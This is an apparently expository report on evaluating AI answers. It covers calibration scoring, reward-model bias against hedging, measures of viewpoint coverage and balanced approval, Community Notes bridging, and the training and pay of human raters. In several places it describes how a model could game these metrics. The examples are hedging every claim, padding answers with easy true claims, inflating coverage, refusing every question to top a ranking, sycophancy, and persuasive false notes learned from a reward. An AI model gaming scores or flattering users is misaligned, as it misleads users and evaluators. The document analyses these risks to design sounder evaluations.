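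After the correction, the penalty on hedged answers shrank in all five models. A reward model still scored the direct version higher when it could pick out the correct answer by itself, but scored the hedged version higher when it couldn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1 percent.

The strength of the correction matters. In a second test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the answers and measured the correlation between the label each reward model preferred and whether that model had picked the right answer. A correlation of 0 means no relation.

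| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full strength doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for the other two. At one and a half times full strength, almost no correlation remained. The preference for confident wording evidently contains some information about which answers are right, and removing too much of the bias removes that information too. Developers should choose the strength separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers. Fein's team didn't train a language model with the corrected rewards, so it is unknown whether users would get better calibrated answers.

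### Hedging everything

A model trained hard against overconfidence may attach "possibly" to every claim. The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes this when the model could have given better estimates. A claim that conveys 50 percent confidence scores 0.25 whether it is true or false. If nine claims out of ten are true, hedging them all at 50 percent scores 0.25, while stating them all at 90 percent scores 0.09. A general disclaimer at the end of an answer doesn't help, because it lowers readers' confidence in every claim equally and so doesn't show which claims are more likely to be true.

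A calibration score alone is easier to game. A model that conveyed 60 percent confidence in every claim and was right six times out of ten would have no calibration error, but readers could not tell from its wording which claims to check.

With an announced threshold, a model that always says "I don't know" scores 0. A model that answers everything and is right 90 percent of the time would average 0.6 at the 75 percent threshold, so it should rank higher. In the 2026 test, however, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so refusing every question would have scored higher. These scores are a fair measure of the models' overconfidence, but if a model that refuses every question can rank first, the ranking also needs a column showing how many questions each model answered correctly.

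Padding an answer with easy true claims improves its Brier score, just as it raises an average of verdicts. If readers put every claim in the cold answer at 95 percent, adding six true claims at the same confidence would improve its score from 0.23 to 0.09. Scoring only the claims that bear on the question removes most of this advantage.

Constant hedging may also weaken the hedges. Rathi and colleagues had suspected that Japanese speakers might discount expressions of uncertainty because such expressions are so common in Japanese, and their results fit that explanation. Users who see "possibly" in every sentence of a model's answers may likewise start to ignore it. Readings collected before the model's release could then overstate how much caution its wording conveys, so a scheme should collect new ones from time to time.

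## Scoring the range of perspectives

An answer can be accurate and well calibrated but still leave out a seriously held position, so the range of perspectives needs its own score. This score suits only questions with more than one defensible answer.

### Fact, values or both

Before raters see any answers, the scheme's designer should sort the prompts into questions of fact, such as whether antibiotics cure colds, and questions of value, such as whether citizens have a duty to vote. Many political questions involve both. "Should voting be compulsory?" depends partly on whether compulsion raises turnout, which researchers can measure, and partly on how to weigh representation against liberty, which measurement can't settle. The designer can split such a prompt, send the factual part to the checkers, and score the range of perspectives only on the rest.

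Questions of fact can't always be separated from questions of value. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, point out that people hold different values about which sources to believe, and that learning what a policy does can change what they want from it. They suspect that most disputes of fact are about sources and interpretation. If so, checkers should record their evidence with particular care on political topics, though this wouldn't make every disputed fact a matter of opinion.

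An answer that treats a settled fact as open creates false balance, presenting positions as about equally well supported when the evidence clearly favors one. For example, it might give equal space to doctors who say antibiotics don't help with colds and to patients who felt better after taking them. Each sentence could be true, so a rater who checks claims one at a time would pass the whole answer.

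A scheme therefore needs a test for when a position belongs in an answer. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) borrows a definition from Sorensen and colleagues, under which a position is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. If the second condition applied to factual claims, the Great Wall myth would qualify once enough people believed it. It is safer to apply the evidence condition to factual claims and the popularity condition to positions on values. When a popular position on values comes with a false claim attached, the answer should present the position and correct the claim.

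The number of supporters a position needs to be included in an answer depends partly on how many positions the answer has room for. Stray and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for four positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population should find its view there. Because the rule depends on a group's size and not on how plausible its view is, it is easier to apply consistently. They allow exceptions, such as incitement to violence. They did not test the rule, because their study assumed two sides to every issue.

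### Coverage

Coverage is the share of seriously held positions that an answer represents. Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a benchmark for it called OvertonBench, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that public debate treats as acceptable. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each of them three questions from a set of 60. For each question, participants did three things:

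- They wrote a short statement of their own view.
- They rated answers from eight AI models, from 1 to 5, for how well each represented their perspective.
- They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, marking whether they agreed, disagreed or were neutral.

Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The researchers therefore didn't have to list the possible positions themselves, and an answer got no credit for describing a view in a way its supporters didn't recognize.

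One question asked whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and the voting produced six viewpoints. Suppose an answer represents only two of them, the call for stricter laws, held by about 61 percent of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5 percent. Its unweighted coverage is 2 out of 6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of supporters raises the score to 0.66, which is the proportion of participants who would find their own view in the answer. The unweighted score makes missing minority views easier to notice.

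| What was scored | Unweighted | Weighted by supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering one viewpoint per question | 0.17 | not applicable |
| Covering only the largest viewpoint | not applicable | 0.52 |
| Counting a viewpoint if any of the eight models covered it | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Seven of the eight models had a lower weighted score than a hypothetical answer that covered only the most popular view on every question. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

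The scores may also be too harsh. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it, which can keep a large group's average below 4. In a small group, one strict rater could decide whether the viewpoint counts as covered. About 60 people answered each question on average, so a viewpoint held by 5 percent of them is scored by about three people. A scheme that uses this method should set a minimum number of raters for each viewpoint.

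Recruiting supporters of every position for each new model is expensive, so the researchers tested whether an AI could predict the ratings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and their ratings of other answers to the same question. Its typical error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, barely better than the 0.70 from averaging the participant's other ratings. On the 15 political questions used for this test, model rankings based on predicted ratings correlated strongly with those based on human ratings (0.88 on average). The main exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its coverage was 0.23 using human ratings, second lowest of the eight models, but 0.33 using predicted ratings, which would have ranked it second highest. The method is accurate enough to narrow down a list of candidate models but not to make the final choice.

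Coverage is also easy to raise by adding viewpoints, since an extra one can never lower the score. Stray and colleagues criticize the measure for this, because longer answers are harder to read and including one group's view can put off another group. A word limit would deal with most of the problem.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) split crowd answers into separate claims and counted how many of them a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed. A test set should therefore include the same question with and without the user's opinion, to show how sycophancy affects the range of perspectives.

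Every coverage score also depends on whose positions count. Wu and Bodhwani's (2026) survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, found only four eligible studies that tested whether models cover the range of people's views. All four used a whole population as the reference, and none compared countries or subgroups. A developer can't assume that a list of viewpoints drawn from Americans will cover the views of users in Kenya or Japan.

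### Balanced approval

Another approach is to measure whether people on opposite sides both approve of an answer. Stray and colleagues propose a standard they call maximum equal approval. The scorer first discards an answer if another answer scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. From the remaining answers, the scorer picks the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Without the first step, the scorer could pick an answer that both sides dislike equally.

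To test this, the researchers chose 20 contested US issues, all questions of value. For each issue, they took ten prompts, ranging from neutral to highly charged, from Reddit posts. Five AI models answered every prompt in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each position a short paragraph of equal length, in varying order, and ended with the trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and then judged one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

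| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

These are average ratings, not percentages of people who approved, on a scale where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response" and 0.75 means "agree". The two sides rated Grok's usual answers about as evenly as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less, so they fail the first step. The balanced answers met the standard on 60 percent of the issues, and no other kind of answer met it on more than 15 percent.

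Balancing an answer lowered approval surprisingly little. On average, people gave an argument for their own side an approval score of about 0.75 and the balanced answer only 0.06 less. Balance lowered approval more on some issues. On abortion, approval from the conservative side fell by 26 percent, and on moving police funding to social services, approval from the liberal side fell by 14 percent. The researchers attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote that there was no place for school vouchers and no second side to consider.

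That objection differs from a complaint about false balance, although the two can sound alike. An AI model sorted participants' comments by the reasons they gave, and "false balance" appeared in 10 percent of comments on balanced answers that people strongly disliked. Strong dislikes made up only 4 percent of all judgments of balanced answers. Since every issue was a question of value, most participants who complained of false balance were probably rejecting the other side's values, not pointing to lopsided evidence. A form should ask raters who make this complaint to name the claim they think is false, so that a checker can look it up.

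#### Five questions that measure one thing

Participants also rated whether each answer was fair, was biased against their view, summarized the issue well, and included their view. Ratings on all five statements, including approval, rose and fell together and led to much the same conclusions. Stray and colleagues see this as evidence of a single underlying attitude. That is good for a general measure of approval, but it means the statements can't serve as separate scores that show what is wrong with an answer, just as other criteria can't under a halo effect.

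On average, people rated an argument for their own side as slightly fairer than the balanced answer. Training a model on fairness scores from one side only would therefore teach it to take that side. OvertonBench relies on a similar question, whether an answer represents the rater's view, so some of what it records as coverage may be approval.

Raters' positions on the issue matter more than their party. Most of Stray's participants took a mix of liberal and conservative positions across their four issues, and opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the usual left-right divide. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could therefore still be lopsided on the death penalty.

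### Bridging

Bridging infers the sides from the ratings, whereas balanced approval requires knowing them in advance. Bridging then gives weight to approval from people who usually disagree with one another. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write short notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X launched the program in 2021. Similar notes now appear on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes* page says that contributors' ratings are one clue to whether they hold different views.

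Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the core of X's system, which predicts the rating that a user u will give a note n:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μ | How readily raters in general call notes helpful | 0.5 |
| i_u | How much more generous this rater is than others | 0 for a typical rater, 0.1 for a generous one |
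| f_u | The rater's viewpoint | −1 for one camp, +1 for the other |
| f_n | The viewpoint the note appeals to | 0.4 if it pleases the +1 camp, 0 if it favors neither |
| i_n | Approval that the other terms can't explain, used as the note's score | 0 or 0.3 |

Suppose ten typical raters, nine from the +1 camp and one from the −1 camp, rate two notes. The first note is partisan, with f_n = 0.4 and i_n = 0. The nine rate it 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the other rater gives it 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, for an average of 0.82. The second note has f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.3, so everyone rates it 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A simple average ranks the partisan note higher. Bridging ranks the second note higher because it scores each note by i_n, which is 0 for the partisan note and 0.3 for the other. The partisan note's score stays at 0 even if more raters from the +1 camp vote.

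The software starts with none of these numbers and no information about anyone's politics. It searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. The viewpoint terms explain as much of the ratings as they can, and the shared approval left over becomes i_n. On X, the resulting viewpoint number corresponds closely to the left-right political divide. Raters of AI answers might divide differently, for example over whether they like long or short answers, so a developer should check what the viewpoint term has captured before trusting the scores.

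Bridging also needs a lot of ratings. The software pulls each note's score towards zero with a fixed penalty, so that a handful of raters don't have too much influence. The penalty matters less as ratings accumulate. In a simplified example where the penalty carries the same weight as five ratings, a note that would otherwise score 0.3 gets 0.15 after five ratings and 0.27 after fifty. The same people must also rate many of the same items, because the software can only infer their viewpoints by comparing their votes. A typical rating project, in which three strangers score each answer once, would not produce enough overlap.

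#### AI-written notes

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed that AI models should write notes but only people should rate them. They also suggested using the ratings to train the AI models. A reward model would predict how users with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and the likely bridging score calculated from those predictions would be the reward. They warn that a model trained this way could learn to write persuasive but false notes, or settle on a bland, inoffensive style.

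Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested the writing half of the proposal on the live platform. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their system posted 1,614 notes, which X labeled as AI-written. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using about 108,000 ratings. On the 0-to-1 scale, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI notes were rated higher overall, but Li and Bakker's phrase "across the political spectrum" somewhat overstates the advantage among right-leaning raters.

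A smaller share of AI notes than human notes reached the "helpful" status that makes a note public (13.1 percent against 18.0 percent). X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, and the penalty lowers the scores of notes with fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher than the human notes, 0.21 to 0.18.

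Raters can attach reasons to their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58 percent against 51) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15 percent against 22). But among ratings below "helpful", they marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24 and 23 percent, not a significant difference). They also said more often that AI notes weren't needed, in many cases because the system had corrected a joke. The study measured what raters thought of the notes and how reputable their sources were, but didn't independently check whether each note was true.

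### Two hard cases

The false answer about colds from earlier could appeal to both liberals and conservatives, since there is no obvious reason for the belief about green mucus to divide them. If both groups like it equally, it gets balanced approval and a high bridging score. Measuring coverage wouldn't reveal the error either, since people who hold the mistaken belief would feel well represented.

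Stray and colleagues expect their standard to push models towards accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They cite a 2025 study by Martel and colleagues which found that political motives help crowdsourced fact-checking. This seems right when an error hurts somebody's case. If an answer on compulsory voting claimed that no country fines people for not voting, opponents would have good reason to object, since fines are part of their argument. But such objections won't catch errors that suit both sides or that neither side cares about. Stray and colleagues leave the effect on accuracy to future work.

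In the reverse case, one side rejects a true answer. Stray and colleagues use "is climate change occurring?" as their example of a factual question. Suppose one answer says yes, and another treats the question as open and gives each side a paragraph. The ratings below are invented. As before, μ is 0.5 and the viewpoints are +1 and −1.

| | "It is occurring" | "The question is open" |
|---|---|---|
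| Approval from people who accept climate change | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Approval from people who doubt it | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Coverage | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gap in approval | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bridging score | 0 | 0.1 |

All three methods choose the answer with false balance. Adjusting the formulas will not fix this, because none of them contains any information about what is true.

Checkers must therefore review an answer's factual claims before anyone scores its range. A seriously false claim should fail the answer, and a question with a settled factual answer should get no range score. The score is useful for questions such as whether to tax carbon. Some raters who doubt global warming will still mark down a fair answer about the tax because it treats warming as a fact. If the form lets them indicate that they are objecting to a fact, a checker can review the claim and the developer can analyze those ratings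 separately, instead of training the model to drop the fact.

This arrangement gives the checkers considerable power, since deciding that a question is settled also decides which views drop out of the score. If most of the checkers lean one way, their leaning will affect the scores before the balanced panel has seen anything. Stray's method can help here too. People from both sides can review the list of questions marked as settled and challenge any entry, as long as they bring evidence and don't simply vote it down.

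## Choosing and training raters

A rating scheme involves several jobs that call for different people. Those who check claims can overrule everyone else, so choosing them matters more than any formula. Credentials are only a rough guide to who is suitable.

| Job | Suitable raters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a claim that a public source settles | Crowd raters who have passed a test | They can find the evidence, and practice helps |
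| Checking a specialist claim | Experts in that field | A lay reader may find the right source and misread it |
| Judging how sure the wording sounds | Ordinary native speakers | The scheme needs to know how users will hear it |
| Judging whether an answer presents a position fairly | People who hold that position | Others may not notice a distortion |
| Noticing that a supportive reply takes the user's side | People with clinical training | Lay raters missed two cases in five |

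### Crowd raters or experts

The strongest recent evidence for using crowd raters is the DeepMind study, in which unselected people who could search the web reached 82.7 percent accuracy after practice. Two comparisons favor people with more training. Hosking's crowd workers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and Chi's lay raters missed endorsement that clinicians saw. But both comparisons treated the more expert group's judgments as correct, so the experts were bound to do better.

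Expertise doesn't guarantee good checking either. Huang's specialists, working in their own fields, judged only about three in five hidden test claims correctly. Their task was harder than the crowd's, but they did poorly enough that experts should also have to pass an entry test.

Experts also cost much more. At Mercor's rates for licensed professionals, the time one of Bologna's physicians spent judging an answer sentence by sentence would cost roughly 10 to 26 dollars. In most schemes, it will therefore make sense for crowd raters to check what they can look up and send experts the specialist claims and anything they mark "cannot tell".

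An entry test of 20 claims is too short to screen raters reliably. If the pass mark is 17, a rater who is right 90 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of passing, but one who is right 75 percent of the time has a 23 percent chance. The test also needs about as many false claims as true ones. If 14 of the 20 were true, a rater could score 70 percent by accepting every claim.

### Time and field

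Good raters can still produce bad ratings if their working conditions don't let them follow the instructions. The client in Bianet's report, for example, sharply cut the time for each task. Jain's raters needed more than four minutes to check a difficult sentence, so an answer with eight such sentences takes over half an hour. If a rater has only ten minutes, they can check two of the sentences and have to judge the other six by how they sound, even if the instructions say to look things up.

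Raters working outside their field are likely to let an answer's style affect their accuracy scores. A lawyer rating an answer about drug interactions may not be able to check its claims, but she can still tell whether it is clear, polite and well organized. Telling her to rate only the parts she understands doesn't solve this, because a dangerous claim may be in the parts she skips. The form should have an "outside my field" option that sends the answer to someone else, and raters shouldn't lose pay for choosing it. If they choose it often, the manager is recruiting the wrong people or assigning the work badly.

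### Frame-of-reference training

Most research on training raters concerns people who judge other people, such as managers appraising staff or examiners marking medical students. The most studied method is frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters to apply a shared standard. Each of its five steps can be adapted to AI answers.

1. **Define the qualities.** The trainer goes through each quality and its scale. For accuracy, this means saying that the score depends on whether evidence supports the claims, and that tone and length don't count.
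2. **Show examples at each level.** Raters see what a low, middling and high score looks like, and the trainer points to the features that put each example there.
3. **Practise.** Raters score new examples on their own.
4. **Compare with expert scores.** Each rater sees the expert score and how far off they were.
5. **Discuss the reasons.** Raters explain their scores, and the trainer explains the expert one.

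In *Teaching raters to see*, Setnik, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the central skill as separating what a rater observed from what the rater inferred. "The answer names a hospital" is an observation, while "the writer knows medicine" is an inference. They recommend starting with short, isolated examples and immediate feedback, then moving to realistic ones, and finally having raters discuss their disagreements with an expert. Software can run the first stage, which saves expert time. They found this feasible in a small pilot, with promising but early results on reliability.

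In training, raters should score an answer before they see the expert score. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study based on interviews with 16 examiners about this kind of training. Examiners who knew the expert panel's score before watching a performance thought less hard about the performance. Some also dismissed the panel's score when they found its justification unconvincing, so expert scores need good written reasons.

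*I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of eight people to score videos of kindergarten classes on a detailed scale. The raters took a two-day course, scored five videos independently, received individual feedback and took part in a group discussion. They then did the same with five more videos before starting on the other 77. Their agreement, measured by a statistic on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.672 to 0.861. The study had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the training.

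### Why warning raters about errors isn't enough

A cheaper kind of training only describes common rating errors, such as the halo effect or leniency, and tells raters to avoid them. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, cite studies in which this training reduced the errors, but also evidence that it can make ratings less accurate. An early report, *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, similarly concluded that error training reduces errors but has virtually no effect on accuracy.

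Researchers usually detect a halo effect by checking whether a rater gives similar scores for different qualities. If an answer deserves 5 each for accuracy, relevance and clarity, a rater who has just heard about the halo effect may give it 5, 4 and 3 to avoid looking careless. This removes the apparent error but makes two of the scores wrong. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of accuracy and measures of rating errors such as halo and leniency. A manager who tracks these errors therefore learns almost nothing about whether the raters are right.

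Rosales Sánchez's team also ran its own comparison with 85 students, divided into four training groups and an untrained one. Students who learned about rating errors knew more about biases afterwards. But the group that received every kind of training, including frame-of-reference training, gave ratings of an employee's work that were closest to the experts'. Each group had only 15 to 19 students, so this is weak evidence about which kind of training helped.

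Warning raters that "confident answers may be wrong" could fail in the same way. They might mark down all confident answers, including true ones, without getting better at finding false claims.

### How much the training helps

The main evidence for frame-of-reference training is a meta-analysis by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), *Rater training revisited*, which included over four times as many studies as its 1994 predecessor. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that it found an average effect on accuracy of 0.50 standard deviations, down from 0.83 in the earlier analysis. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means that the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69 percent of untrained ones, compared with about 80 percent for an effect of 0.83. The smaller figure is safer for planning. Roch and colleagues also found that the gain depends on how researchers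 measure accuracy, and that training helped most with ranking people correctly on each quality and recalling what those people had done.

In four experiments at three American universities, researchers randomly assigned 471 students to 45 minutes of either frame-of-reference training or general instruction about assessment. Everyone then scored two filmed meetings, one led by a weak manager and one by a strong manager. Both groups gave the strong manager similar scores, but the students without frame-of-reference training gave the weak manager higher scores on five of the six ratings.

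The difference between the two managers accounted for 54.6 percent of the variation in the trained students' scores, but only 33.5 percent in the untrained students' scores. Raters' disagreement about the size of that difference accounted for 13.0 percent among trained students and 22.8 percent among untrained students. Training evidently helped people recognize poor work, which is encouraging for anyone who wants raters to catch bad answers. But there was only one weak manager and one strong one, so something else about the two people could explain part of the difference.

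Only the trained students had practised on a video and received feedback, so practice may have accounted for most of their improvement. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) tested this by giving its control group a more demanding alternative than usual. Making repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The instruction in how to rate accurately made raters agree more with one another but no more accurate than the control group, so judging the course by agreement between raters would have made the instruction look successful.

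#### Trials with surgeons and examiners

Results from medicine are weaker still. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot tying. Training had no significant effect on reliability or validity, though the estimates favored it and the confidence intervals were wide enough to include a modest benefit. Reliability stayed below 0.8, the usual minimum for high-stakes tests.

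*Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) reviewed 14 studies of training for physicians who assess trainees. None of the four studies on technical skills found a benefit, and six of the ten on other skills found none either. Many of the studies were small. The only one the reviewers considered high quality did find that training improved agreement for eight months, but the training was a four-day workshop.

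The newest large trial in Thampy's review involved 171 examiners at 12 medical schools. The trained group spent 35 minutes watching an excellent and a borderline performance, reading explanations of the expert scores, and discussing them. Overall, they were no more accurate than the control group, but they scored borderline performances more accurately, and examiners whose scores had been far from the others' moved closer to them. In a study of 36 physical therapists, training improved accuracy for at least a month, but not among those who were already accurate.

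Together, these results suggest training people on borderline and poor work, where they are weakest, and spending most of the time on practice with feedback. They also suggest checking whether training makes raters harsher, as several studies in Thampy's review found it did for examiners. Harsher rating could look like better error detection if nobody counts how often raters reject good work.

### What carries over to AI answers

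This training research all concerns judgments of people at work or in medical and classroom settings. None of it shows that frame-of-reference training makes anyone better at rating AI answers, though some of the findings probably transfer better than others.

This training should transfer best to qualities that depend on a shared standard. Judging whether a reply to a distressed person only comforts them or also endorses their account of a quarrel is the same general kind of judgment as whether a manager showed sensitivity in a meeting. Clear definitions and contrasting examples could plausibly help lay raters tell comfort from endorsement, though Chi and colleagues didn't try training them.

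Factual accuracy is different because raters can't judge it from a shared standard alone. They have to look up whether green mucus calls for antibiotics, for example. Practice in searching, reading sources and recording evidence is closer to the skill they need, and it fits McCusker and Hauenstein's result better than long explanations of the scale do. Relying on expert scores is also riskier here. Most of these studies treat experts' consensus as the correct score, which is reasonable for rating a manager's performance. But if an expert is wrong about a fact, raters will all learn the same mistake and agree with each other more. Each practice answer therefore needs a source that raters can inspect and challenge.

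### Training in probability judgment

Checkers who report how sure they are of a verdict also need to be able to turn doubt into a sensible number. The best evidence on teaching this skill comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, in which volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared forecasters who took a course in probabilistic reasoning with others who didn't. The course took less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Over four years, the forecasters who took it had Brier scores 6 to 11 percent better than those who didn't. Practice also improved accuracy, independently of the course.

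Forecasters eventually found out whether they were right, but raters seldom do. A rating scheme would have to give checkers that feedback by testing them on claims with known answers, asking for a verdict and a probability on each, and showing them their record. A checker who was right on only 12 of the 20 verdicts to which she gave a 90 percent probability can see that she should report lower probabilities or search longer. The readers who judge how sure an answer sounds should skip this training, because it would make them less like the users they represent.

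### A session on confident but false answers

The following 90-minute session is meant to teach raters who check claims to reach the same verdict on a claim however confidently it is worded. It combines the methods above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

Before the session, the trainer collects short answers on everyday topics, half of them true and half false, and writes a confident and a hesitant version of each. If every confident practice answer were false, raters would learn to distrust confidence, which would be a new bias. An expert records a verdict on each answer and copies out the source passage that supports the verdict.

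**Definitions and examples (20 minutes).** The trainer explains that checkers judge only whether the evidence supports a claim, and that other people will rate how sure the claim sounds. The group then looks at examples of each level in both tones.

| Level | Sounds sure | Sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a false claim that a reader might act on | "Green mucus means you need antibiotics." | "I'm not certain, but green mucus may mean you need antibiotics." |
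| Contains a false claim that wouldn't change what a reader does | "Antibiotics don't work on colds. Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938." | "I believe antibiotics don't work on colds. Fleming discovered penicillin in about 1938, I think." |
| Contains no false claim | "Mucus color alone can't show whether you need antibiotics." | "As far as I know, mucus color alone can't show whether you need antibiotics." |

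Fleming made his discovery in 1928. Both versions in each row get the same accuracy score.

**Practice with feedback (35 minutes).** Raters check eight answers alone, two for each combination of tone and truth. Before choosing a verdict on an answer, they copy the source passage that decided it. They see the expert's verdict and passage as soon as they submit their own. Raters have a little over four minutes per answer, so each answer should contain only one claim that requires searching.

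**Discussion (15 minutes).** The trainer picks the answers that divided the group. Suppose a rater accepted the claim about green mucus because a doctor once gave her antibiotics for it. The trainer asks her to separate what she observed (a prescription) from what she inferred (that the color was the reason for it). The trainer then asks the group to find a sentence in a medical source that supports the inference. If a rater finds better evidence than the expert's, the trainer sends the answer back for review instead of defending the old verdict.

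**Test (20 minutes).** Raters check eight more answers, simpler and on new topics, without feedback. Half the group sees the confident version of each answer and half sees the hesitant version, so any difference in verdicts comes from the tone. With 20 raters each checking two false answers in each tone, the trainer gets 40 verdicts on confident false answers and 40 on hesitant ones. If raters accept 16 of the confident ones and 6 of the hesitant ones, tone still sways them and they need more practice. The trainer also compares verdicts on the true answers, because raters who now reject true claims for sounding sure have become suspicious without becoming more careful.

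Raters will need reminders after the session. Fong and colleagues cite research showing that tired raters become less consistent over long periods of scoring. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, notes that people who score test answers rarely get immediate feedback because preparing it takes so much effort. Attali proposes having software choose some of the answers to use as feedback items during normal work. The trainer could reuse the session's answers this way, adding one or two to each day's work and swapping the tone so that raters can't rely on memory.

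## Paying raters for accurate judgments

Raters who know how to check a claim may not bother if a quick guess earns them as much. Some common pay schemes even reward a verdict that the rater believes is wrong. Suppose a rater looks up an AI answer's claim that green mucus during a cold means you need antibiotics. She is now 70 percent sure the claim is false, but expects 80 percent of her colleagues to pass it because the belief is so common. If she is paid for agreeing with them, she can expect to earn more by passing it too.

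### Paying raters to match one another

Suppose a rater thinks a claim is 70 percent likely to be wrong but expects a randomly chosen colleague to pass it 80 percent of the time. If she earns $1 for being right, failing the claim is worth 70 cents on average and passing it 30 cents. If she earns the $1 for giving the same verdict as the colleague, passing it is worth 80 cents and failing it 20 cents, so she earns more by giving a verdict she thinks is wrong. Paying her to match a majority makes the problem worse. If five colleagues each have an independent 80 percent chance of passing the claim, most of them will pass it 94 percent of the time, so failing it is worth about 6 cents.

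Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) state in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that paying raters for matching each other is safe only if each rater expects her verdict, whatever it is, to be the most common one among colleagues judging the same item. This is usually true of easy claims, but not for a rater who has found something the others missed, whose verdict the developer most needs.

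A manager can create the same incentive without paying for matches. If raters lose access to future work when their agreement scores are low, they will learn to guess what everyone else will say.

### Hidden gold questions

The simplest alternative is to mix gold questions, whose right answers the manager already knows, into ordinary work and base a bonus on how well raters answer them. These pass rates show how much the number of gold questions matters.

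| Gold questions | Pass mark | Chance of a bonus if right 90% of the time | Chance of a bonus if right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81% | 56% |
| 20 | 17 | 87% | 23% |
| 100 | 83 | 99% | 4% |

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. They also modeled how raters would respond to such a test if they cared only about pay and effort. As the test gets longer, a good rater becomes almost certain to pass, so she can ease off until she is close to the pass mark. The company's loss from being unable to observe her effort therefore shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. Paying a small amount for each correct gold answer, instead of setting a single pass mark, gives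 raters some reward for extra care at every level.

#### Who writes them

Gold questions need nearly certain answers, because a wrong answer to a question that divides thoughtful people doesn't show that the rater guessed. Liu and colleagues suggest using a reward model to find the pairs of answers where it predicts people's preference most confidently, then having experts choose gold questions from those pairs. In most of the six preference datasets they tested, the reward model matched the human choice more than 90 percent of the time on the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

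This shortcut is risky for accuracy ratings. Reward models tend to give lower scores to hesitant wording, so the pairs with the largest score gaps may be ones where the better answer also sounds more confident. A rater who judges by tone would then pass the test. Experts should write some of the gold questions, including false answers that sound confident and true answers that sound unsure.

#### How raters spot them

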